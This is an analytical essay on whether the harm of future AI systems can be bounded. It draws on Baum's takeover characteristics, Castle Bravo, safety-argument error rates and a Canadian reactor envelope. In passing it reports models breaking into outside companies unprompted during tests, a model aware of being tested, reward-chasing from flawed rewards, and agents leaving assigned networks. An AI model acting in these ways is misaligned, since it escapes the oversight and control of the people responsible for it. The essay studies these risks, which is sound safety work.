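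Whether a model counts as a jump in capability can depend on the scale used to measure it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports outside estimates that put Anthropic's Mythos model on the existing trend of Epoch's public index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model was above the earlier trend. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale measures capability in equal units, as degrees measure temperature. Without such a scale, "a small step" has no fixed meaning, and a limit on the size of steps is hard to specify.

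Some researchers think apparent jumps in capability come from how people score the tests, though others have disputed this for several years. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ends it. A model that gets each step right with probability *q* completes the attack with probability *q*²⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
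| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

These four models improve gradually on a test of single steps, while on a test of whole attacks the ability seems to appear suddenly. The sceptics are right that a tester who had measured single steps would have expected this. But victims suffer from completed attacks, so harm can jump even when the underlying skill does not. To forecast the jump, a developer has to know in advance which chain of steps matters and how long it is.

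*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on common limits tied to log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's best unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November.

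One advantage of log-perplexity is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it helps forecast a model's strength but objects to using it as a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show the problem. The last column gives Anthropic's index of abilities.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
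|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A limit might also push developers toward a riskier method. Kaplan expects them to train a smaller model much harder with rewards, and flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Among four recent models in Anthropic's automated audits, larger models misbehaved less, with scores ranging from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested.

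Pachocki acknowledges a further difficulty, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Near that floor, a tiny improvement may mean a large gain in ability, so equal steps in log-perplexity would become steadily less safe.

Tests of ability can also run out of hard questions. METR estimates the longest programming task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put any upper limit on its ability. A developer in this position cannot say how capable its latest model is and has even less basis for predicting the ability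 of the next one.

### Abilities that a catastrophe would need

An assessor might avoid measuring general ability by finding something every catastrophe requires and showing that the system lacks it. In the same way, a fire requires oxygen, so one cannot start in a sealed room full of nitrogen, whatever the furniture is made of.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the most careful attempt for language models. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took seven characteristics from earlier writing on how AI might seize control of the world, and compared them with the models of the day. Six concern the ability to take over and the seventh concerns goals. In simplified form,

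risk = (probability that the system could take over) × (probability of catastrophe if it could)

If the system clearly lacks the abilities, the first factor is close to zero, and the assessor does not need to determine what goals the system would have.

| Characteristic | Models in 2024, in Baum's assessment | Has this changed by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own abilities | Only in narrow areas; people led the research | Partly |
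| Strategy | Poor at basic planning | Largely, on well-defined tasks |
| Manipulating people | Some skill, including deception | Present already |
| Hacking | A tool in human hands | Yes |
| Developing new technology | Help for human researchers | Partly |
| Economic productivity | Promising, but developers lost money | Partly |
| Goals that would lead to catastrophe | Unclear | Still unclear |

Baum concluded that the probability that the 2024 models could take over was low, perhaps very low. Their weakest capability was strategy. GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, which takes a little planning. Two years later, models were completing programming tasks that take a person a day or more. Baum said hacking would become a takeover concern if systems did it by themselves, and models have since broken into outside companies during tests without anyone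 telling them to. In research, OpenAI's models have settled long-standing open problems in mathematics, although laboratory experiments still need equipment and time.

Baum wrote that self-improvement would be a much bigger concern if existing models did most of the leading research on new ones. From August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and took part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Claude's 26% is not yet most of the research, but the large gap that Baum saw in 2024 has mostly closed.

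Baum's analysis was a fair account of the models that existed, and he warned that the list might be neither necessary nor sufficient. He also declined to put the probability at zero, because models might have abilities that nobody had found, or might hide them. His judgments of "clearly lacks" quickly went out of date, which matters for any decision about an unbuilt system. Baum recommended watching for changes in the seven characteristics and being ready to act more forcefully. The list serves that purpose well, but it doesn't set a limit on what an unbuilt system could do.

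Even for a finished model, showing that an ability is missing takes more evidence than companies have offered. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, partly because a survey of its staff suggested that the model could not do the job. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, citing its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field. But METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that a model could speed up research substantially before it could take over the whole job. An ability of this kind develops gradually and can do damage before it is complete.

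Choosing which item is necessary is harder still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, traces how a first failure could spread, defeat attempts to stop it and prevent recovery. For a system acting by itself, the paper examines capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic skill and the weakness of safeguards. It does not treat these as a universal checklist, because a person can cause severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, and a company can cause it through careless deployment.

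Baum's list describes the AI system, while the Sienickis also examine the people and institutions around it. This gives an assessor more places to look for a missing item, since a disaster that society can interrupt need not become a catastrophe. It also adds routes, and an item blocks only the routes that pass through it:

| Route to catastrophe | Needs self-improvement? | Needs dangerous goals in the AI? | Needs human help? |
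|---|---|---|---|
| One system rapidly gains power | Probably | Yes | Perhaps not |
| People hand over the economy bit by bit | No | Not at first | Yes |
| A group uses the system to make a weapon | No | No | Yes |

No column has a "yes" in every row. Showing that a system cannot improve itself rules out the first route but leaves the others open, so the Sienickis warn against drawing conclusions about overall risk from one blocked route. They think claims of extinction need separate support, because people live in many places and some would probably survive even a very large disaster. That may put a useful limit on some scenarios, but permanent loss of human control, another outcome they consider, need not involve a disaster.

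### Access, physics and computation

An AI system can act only through what it can reach, however intelligent it is. Access comes closest to a measurable limit on what an unbuilt system could do, because the developer chooses it. Suppose a model runs on an isolated computer and works only on mathematical proofs. A simple program checks each proof, and the only signal that leaves the room is "valid" or "invalid". Because the model can choose between only two messages, it could do little harm through that channel, even if it is brilliant. An assessor could bound that harm without knowing anything about the model's abilities or goals, provided the isolation holds.

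The drawback is that the model cannot do much else. Developers want models that write software, read messages and run experiments, and they already grant access on a very large scale. Infobae reports that Anthropic found more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working simultaneously on its internal platform. Its monitors reviewed over a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Any bound on systems like these would have to cover everything the agents can reach and everything people do with their answers, since a text channel can carry instructions for making a weapon.

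Physical limits would also constrain an unbuilt AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", a line quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. An AI that designs a drug still has to wait for cells to grow in an experiment. Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard for anyone to predict. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

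Physics also sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing, but that minimum is too far below what current chips use to offer reassurance. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation in training, which is more than 200,000 times Landauer's minimum for an operation that erases a thousand bits. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes these chips about 19 gigawatt-hours. At that minimum, it would take about 80 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds.

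The theory of computation limits what any intelligence can work out. A 128-bit encryption key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine trying a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, even if a superintelligence were doing the guessing. But nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break the ciphers in common use. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Eight technology companies and the US government have urged a rapid move to newer methods, according to thezvi in *AI #197*.

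Attackers can often avoid solving a hard problem. Hackers, for example, commonly get in through a software flaw or by tricking an employee. Many problems that would take too long to solve exactly also have approximate solutions that are good enough. A system trying to cause harm would need only an adequate plan, which it could revise as events unfolded.

The same theory also limits what an assessor can determine about an AI system. In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. Engineers can still prove things about programs that they write to be easy to check, but today's models are very different from such programs because their behaviour is spread over billions of learned numbers.

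These limits are hard to rely on because a catastrophe can require very little material or energy. The first test bomb split about one kilogram of material. A disease that doubled its cases every three days would need only 33 doublings, or about 100 days, to go from one person to eight billion. Immunity, distance and quarantine would slow a real epidemic long before that, but the pathogen would still copy itself using its victims' energy. The physicists at Los Alamos could show that burning air loses heat faster than it makes it. An epidemic similarly grows only if each patient infects more than one other person on average, but no law of physics keeps that number below one.

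### Evidence that would settle the question

To test whether a cap on training compute would limit dangerous abilities, developers could train the best model they can each year with a fixed amount of compute, say 10²⁴ operations, and publish its scores on those abilities. If the scores levelled off for several years while companies kept spending heavily on research, that would begin to suggest that a cap sets a real limit. A new method could still end the plateau, as reasoning models showed in 2024. If the scores kept rising, regulators would at least learn how fast to lower the cap.

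The best evidence for the step between models would be a record of forecasts. Before each training run, a developer could write down the highest score it thinks possible on each dangerous ability, and outsiders could check the forecasts afterwards. By the rule for clean records, 300 forecasts in a row that no model exceeded would support a failure rate below 1 in 100. A company that trained three frontier models a year and forecast ten abilities for each would take ten years to collect that many. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than 300 independent forecasts, because the abilities of one model tend to rise together. A single large surprise, such as the one OpenAI had in mathematics, would count heavily against the method.

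The claim that an AI could not cause a catastrophe because it lacks a necessary ability is easier to refute than to confirm. Several independent teams could try to design a route to catastrophe that doesn't require that ability, without publishing what they find. One credible route would refute the claim. If every team failed, the claim would gain some support, but less than the law of energy conservation gave the physicists' conclusion.

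Some of the relevant evidence already exists inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host outside evaluators with access similar to employees', and Kaplan wants them to test internal models before release. But evaluators may see far more than they can publish, as METR did, and the public then has to take their judgement on trust. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. A record of forecasts would avoid much of that conflict, because an evaluator could publish whether each limit held without revealing how the developer built the model.

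## How far to trust a bound when the argument behind it may be wrong

The argument behind a bound may rely on a false theory, contain an arithmetic error, or leave out a way of causing harm that nobody thought of. The estimate *E* may then be lower than the real harm *H* for some possible system without the assessor knowing. People disagree about how much weight to give this possibility when the calculated risk is already tiny.

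### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Scientists had predicted a yield of 5 to 6 megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), or 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020). The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and a member of a Japanese fishing crew died.

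The usual explanation is the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), the designers expected lithium-6 to add to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing. But lithium-7 quickly turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and this almost tripled the yield. Nielsen, a scientist who once worked at Los Alamos, is glad that physicists were wrong about lithium and not about the nitrogen in the air.

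In the nitrogen calculation, physicists deliberately exaggerated each uncertain quantity. If the usual story is true, the same policy could have caught the lithium error. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, so treating all of it as a source of tritium would have multiplied the possible supply by 2.5. If the yield rose in proportion, a prediction of 6 megatons would have become 15, the actual yield, though so exact a match is luck. But people exaggerate only the quantities they are unsure about, and designers who were confident that lithium-7 did nothing would have had no reason to include it.

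The usual story may not be true, however. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history based on the test's records, report that the designers had calculated a maximum yield before the test, and that the 15-megaton explosion was within it. The organisers used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people, and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment.

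The forecast of the fallout failed, even though the planners had exaggerated three of the quantities in it.

| Quantity | Usual value | Value for Bravo |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of significant fallout | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Smallest particles counted | 100 micrometres | 70 micrometres |
| Extra angle on each side for sideways spread | 10° | 15° |

The change in particle size alone doubled the area that the planners treated as dangerous. But they assumed that the fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide, and that debris from higher up would fall too slowly to do much harm. The actual cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse coral grains fell out of it quickly. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours.

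Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test later that spring also produced an enormous cloud. Both worked for institutions with ties to the testing programme, which is a reason for caution about their defence of the planners, but here they are criticising the forecast. The planners had chosen cautious numbers for a model that was wrong about where the fallout came from.

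The planners of the Bravo test had some warning. After a similar test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris, and many assumed that the rest was trapped high in the atmosphere. In July 1953 a scientist reported that some fallout might have come from there, but the planners thought it would fall too slowly to be dangerous. Before the 1952 test, nobody knew how fallout from such a large bomb would behave, so the organisers moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Before Bravo they had a forecast that the inhabited islands were safe, and they left the islanders at home.

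### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, three researchers then at Oxford, turned this problem into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report calculates only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of a catastrophe *X* given that the report's argument *A* is correct. The reader wants P(*X*), which also accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong.

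Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which brings the total to about a thousand times the report's figure. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, the total would barely change, so they would do better to look for errors.

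The total is also about 1 in a million if the report's argument rules out the catastrophe, since that only sets P(*X* | *A*) to zero. The correction matters much less for ordinary hazards. An extra 1 in a million makes no practical difference to a calculated risk of 10%, and an extra 1 in a million chance of a house fire would not justify a second study.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other figure is higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in the example is about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

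### How often scientific work contains errors

The estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is based partly on retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. In a statistical model, the estimated rate rose to between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Even this probably understates the number of serious errors, because journals retract a paper only when somebody notices an error.

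Other evidence concerns smaller mistakes. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1% to 2% of the time, and a check of papers in two leading journals found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. These figures are an imperfect guide to safety reports, because a panel of physicists has more time than a nurse and a rounding error rarely reverses a conclusion. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would still be about a million times larger than the 1 in a billion claimed in the report.

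Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity warms it from within. Their example of a model error is the lithium-7 mistake, though the Bravo fallout forecast is now a better one. For a calculation error, they cite a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

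An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation all are. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.5%, the argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound. Exaggerating the inputs guards against poor measurements and may make up for a small arithmetic error, but it does little to protect against a wrong theory or model.

### What the formula implied for the colliders

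The best-known argument that strangelets from the Brookhaven collider would not destroy the Earth had about 30 steps, and its published bound on the risk was 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

The argument that the collider was safe overlooked the bias that arises because only survivors can look back on a safety record. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this error only after the collider had been running for five years, though the conclusion still held.

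Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider, which was about to start. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion, the risk has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and that the safety report should not be the final word.

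Many physicists would reply that 0.15% is far too high. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not usually mean that the bridge will fall. If the collider argument failed, physicists would return to their earlier belief that the disaster was extremely unlikely. In the earlier example, changing only this fallback probability changes the result greatly.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
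|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

The formula alone therefore cannot show that an experiment is too dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept that dropping a pencil is safe, because there is no plausible way for it to end the world, and the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it. With the collider, physicists had described specific ways a disaster could happen. A critic who says the fallback figure is tiny should give reasons, and those reasons are a second safety argument that others can check.

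### Several arguments in a row

Ord and colleagues recommend several independent arguments, and they praise how Giddings and Mangano dealt with black holes. Giddings and Mangano needed their white-dwarf argument only if tiny black holes do not evaporate and can lose their electric charge. Physicists expect neither, and if the black holes kept their charge, the Earth would already have trapped some made by cosmic rays.

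Arguments can share a weakness, just as safeguards can. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, but both depend on a theory with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 2,000, not the 1 in a million it would be if they were independent. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction used some of the original Brookhaven analysis, so it was not a fully independent check.

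For AI, it is hard to justify a low estimate of the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, because many researchers already think a catastrophe is a serious possibility. Suppose a developer argues in its safety case that the risk from a new system is 1 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 5 in 10,000, or 500 times the developer's figure. A second argument would help most if it relied on different evidence. A developer might combine tests of the model's abilities with physical isolation, which could work even if the tests were misleading. Similarly, moving the islanders before Bravo would have protected them whether or not the fallout forecast was right.

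### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already act this way. They treat many patients for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be well, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm.

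Price thinks that prominent voices in the AI debate forgot this rule in 2023. *Nature* published an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called the warnings fearmongering. *The Washington Post* ran an article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Some of the warnings came from leading researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had enough expertise to dismiss those warnings with the certainty that such high stakes demand. He does not claim to know that the warnings are right.

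He also points to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people would still mean 800 expected deaths. By the formula above, no single safety argument is likely to support a figure that low unless disaster would be very unlikely even if the argument failed.

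The rule covers when to examine a danger, but not what to do about it. It is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, since anyone can describe an enormous disaster. Price's answer is to listen to people with relevant expertise, and there are experts on both sides of the AI debate. He argues that those who dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than those who want people to take it seriously. That is reasonable when deciding whether to study or monitor a risk, which takes few resources. Abandoning a valuable technology would sacrifice much more, so that decision should require more evidence.

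### How complete a list of harms can be

A safety argument that works through a list of dangers does not cover a danger missing from the list. Nielsen gives asbestos, leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer as examples of products whose inventors meant to help people. An advanced AI system that speeds up science could also discover new ways to cause harm, which the assessor would have to list before anyone knew about them.

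A list can also include a harm but miss one of the ways it could happen. Developers had already listed cyberattacks before models broke into outside companies during tests in 2026, but an assessor who considered only criminals using a released model would have missed that possibility.

Assessors can partly measure how incomplete a list is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a developer has recorded 200 incidents with its models, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, the next incident has about a 15% chance of being of a new kind. But the method assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, and incidents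 with a more capable model may not. It also counts a trivial fault the same as a catastrophe.

Some arguments for a bound also cover dangers that nobody has listed. Natural cosmic-ray collisions set off whatever reactions are possible, including ones physicists have never thought of, so the survival of old stars is evidence about those too. Isolating an AI system also protects against unlisted dangers, if they would have to pass through a connection the developer has cut.

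### Imagined disasters and insurers' estimates

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list and quantify the risks on it. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed stories about disasters that have never occurred. A separate group of insurance specialists would then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The organisers would add the results to the estimates for disasters that have happened, publish the total and start again with a new story.

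Their model is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. Insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, time, weight of explosive and wind direction. But the exercise dealt mainly with losses, so it is a weaker precedent for estimating probabilities.

Suppose that a team imagines three AI disasters and the insurers supply the following figures, which are invented.

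| Imagined disaster | Frequency | Loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital computers fail across a region | Once in 20 years | $2 billion | $100 million |
| A cyberattack blacks out a national grid | Once in 100 years | $30 billion | $300 million |
| Someone releases an engineered epidemic | Once in 1,000 years | $5 trillion | $5 billion |

The total is $5.4 billion a year. An analyst who counted only past disasters might have put the risk at zero, and a team that stopped after two stories would have reached $400 million. The exercise corrects some of this underestimation, but a fourth story could add more than the first three together. If the insurers' figures are right, the total is a minimum that rises as people think of more disasters, so the method does not provide the maximum that a bounding analysis needs.

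The method is more useful for finding precautions and for testing frightening scenarios. Because the insurers do not write the scenarios, they can judge them sceptically and give implausible ones a very low probability. A detailed scenario also shows where someone could interrupt it, for instance by watching for users who ask a model how to make a nerve agent.

A written scenario might have helped the islanders near Bikini. Somebody in 1953 could have described fallout from high in the cloud landing on Rongelap, since a scientist had already raised the possibility. Experts who trusted the official forecast would probably have thought it unlikely. But moving the islanders onto a ship was an easy precaution that the organisers had taken the year before, and reading the scenario might have persuaded them to take it again.

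Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the loss estimates against a disaster that has not happened, and that scenario writers tend to imagine events like those they have already heard of. They add that people who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that they have thought of everything, and that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend might choose a kind of harm that nobody had imagined or prepared to detect. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, though this would make it harder for people to share what they learn.

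### Counting the mistakes

The disagreement is partly about measurable facts. Reviewers could estimate P(not *A*) by collecting finished safety arguments from aviation, nuclear power and AI and recording how many turned out to have serious flaws. They could estimate P(*X* | not *A*) less directly, by counting how often a flaw had hidden a real danger. If most flaws proved harmless, as the one in the collider argument did, the physicists' reply would be stronger.

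Two teams could also review the same safety case separately, to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. This is probably an underestimate, because a flaw that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other. Two teams from the same field would both miss the mistakes that everyone in that field makes, so at least one team should come from outside it.

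To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 safety argument in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 comparable arguments and find no serious flaws. AI developers have written far fewer than that. Even if they had written enough, a claim that a system's risk is below 1 in a million would also need evidence that a flawed argument would lead to disaster less than 1 time in 1,000.

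## Whether the finished system stays within what was assessed

Even a correct bound covers only the systems the assessor considered. In the notation used earlier, the finished system *t\** has to be in *T*, and somebody has to check that it is. For wind farms and reactors, an outside authority does or approves the check, and can withhold permission if the design fails. AI developers mostly check their own systems, and a system that passes can still leave the assessed limits long afterward.

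### A reactor chosen ten years after its assessment

In September 2006 Ontario Power Generation, owned by the Canadian province of Ontario, applied to prepare a site for up to four reactors beside its Darlington nuclear station. The province had not chosen a reactor, so the company drew up a parameter envelope. McEachern (2023), in *Use of Plant Parameters Envelope to Encompass the Reactor Designs*, recounts that the company asked six vendors for data on nine designs, cut the list to three and later added a fourth. In 2011 a review panel concluded that the project was unlikely to do significant environmental harm. It also said there should be a new assessment if the province chose a reactor "fundamentally different" from those in the envelope.

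Greenpeace and other groups argued in court that the panel could not have assessed a project for which no reactor had been chosen. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In December 2021 the company chose the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor that was not among the four designs. It had told the panel that the envelope was broad enough for boiling water reactors, but it had lacked the data to assess one. Staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator, noted that the site licence required the company to compare the new reactor with the envelope.

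The envelope had 198 parameters. The reactor was within the limits on 130 and outside them on eight. The other 60 did not apply, such as those for cooling towers, which the reactor does not use. Ontario Power Generation's *Report for the Review of the Environmental Impact Statement* (2023) corrected the number outside the limits from nine to eight. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Darlington New Nuclear Project public summary* explains why the commission's staff accepted all eight.

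| Outside the envelope | Why the staff accepted it |
|---|---|
| Faster withdrawal and larger storage of water for fighting fires (two parameters) | The plant would take less water from the public supply overall |
| Deeper foundations | Construction would disturb the groundwater temporarily, while the original assessment had predicted a permanent change |
| Lower release height and a different mix of radioactive substances in the air (two parameters) | Iodine and carbon-14 would rise slightly, but total emissions would be about 1.5% of the assessed level |
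| More radioactivity in each cubic metre of solid waste, and heavier casks for spent fuel (two parameters) | There would be less waste and less radioactivity in total, and the company would strengthen its roads and equipment |
| A different factor for wind loads | A newer method supported the same conclusion about the buildings |

The staff had found that *t\** was outside *T* but that its harm was still below the bound. The American rule of 2026 treats a reactor that exceeds a limit in the same way. This is reasonable, because limits on foundations and chimneys are only proxies for limits on harm. The staff had a large margin, since four of the reactors would give a member of the public about 1.2 microsieverts of radiation a year, against a legal limit of 1,000. But they could rely on that margin only because they knew how to calculate the harm from a finished reactor.

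McEachern reports that where the reactor did not fit the envelope, the engineers either adjusted the design or, if they could show that this created no unreasonable risk, changed the envelope. The revised envelope covers five designs, including the one the company had already chosen. If an owner can change the limits after choosing the design, the limits mean little unless somebody else has to approve the change. At Darlington the Commission had to approve the change after a public hearing, and it gave Indigenous nations, campaign groups and others about C$264,000 to study the documents.

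### What the objectors said

Forty people and organisations made submissions, and more than a dozen argued that the BWRX-300 was fundamentally different from the reactors in the original assessment, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Decision DEC 24-H2* (2024). They pointed out that no BWRX-300 was operating anywhere, that it needed much deeper foundations and different fuel, and that nobody had properly analysed an accident involving several units at once. It also has a single cooling circuit, so steam from the core drives the turbine directly, whereas the reactors originally assessed have a second circuit between the core and the turbine.

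Northwatch, an environmental group, noticed that smaller storage pools would force workers to move spent fuel sooner, exposing them to higher doses of radiation. The company replied that it would move the fuel after about 8 years instead of 10, and would only need to change its working procedures.

Several First Nations objected to the age of the assessment. A newer law requires assessors to study a project's effects on Indigenous peoples and their rights more fully than the old law did. The headline of Energi Media's *Ontario to build first SMR based on 'fictitious amalgam'* (SMR means small modular reactor) criticizes the panel for assessing a composite plant that nobody intended to build.

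The Commission ruled in April 2024 that the reactor was not fundamentally different and needed no new assessment. No law defined "fundamentally different", so the Commission consulted the dictionary and asked whether the reactor differed in something essential or basic. It held that the assessment remained valid despite its age. The company applied separately for a licence to build the first reactor, and the Commission decided that application in its *Record of Decision DEC 24-H3* (2025).

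The objectors had a good argument about the wording. A single cooling circuit is a basic feature of a reactor, and the dictionary definition of "essential" doesn't settle whether the word means essential to the engineering or to the effects on the environment. Their argument about routine harm was much weaker, because the emissions were far below the assessed level. Their complaint about accidents needs its own analysis, since low routine emissions don't address it.

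### No averaging

In April 2012 the turbine maker Vestas telephoned the Planning Inspectorate to ask whether a developer could build a mixture of turbines that fitted the limits of a wind farm's envelope on average, even if some did not. The Inspectorate replied that everything must fall within both the consent and the environmental assessment, with "no averaging out" (*Advice to Vestas*, 2012).

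Suppose the height limit is 200 metres, and a developer builds 30 turbines of 180 metres and 10 of 240. The average is 195 metres, but people on the beach will see 10 turbines taller than any the assessors considered.

The same rule matters for AI because developers run many copies of a model. If a company runs 30,000 agents and 99.9% stay inside their assigned network, 30 are outside it. Jared Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train would not show that the company complied with a cap at that level, since one larger model would breach it.

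### An envelope for an AI model

The author invented the envelope below and its limits as an illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it. In the example, a company wants to train a model for its own engineers.

| Feature and limit | Who could verify it | What would breach it | Whether a breach is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, including any later training | An inspector with records of chips and electricity | Extra training, or a run on undeclared computers | Partly: the company can delete the model if nobody has copied it |
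| Tools and network: approved tools on a closed network | Outside testers who attack the network and read its logs | A faulty setting, a careless engineer or the model's own efforts | The company can cut the connection, but cannot undo what the model did outside |
| Copies: 10,000 at once | An auditor with access to the system that authorises each copy | Copies running outside that system | Yes, while the company controls every copy |
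| Users: 500 named employees | An auditor with the account records | A shared or stolen account | The company can block the account, but cannot take back answers |
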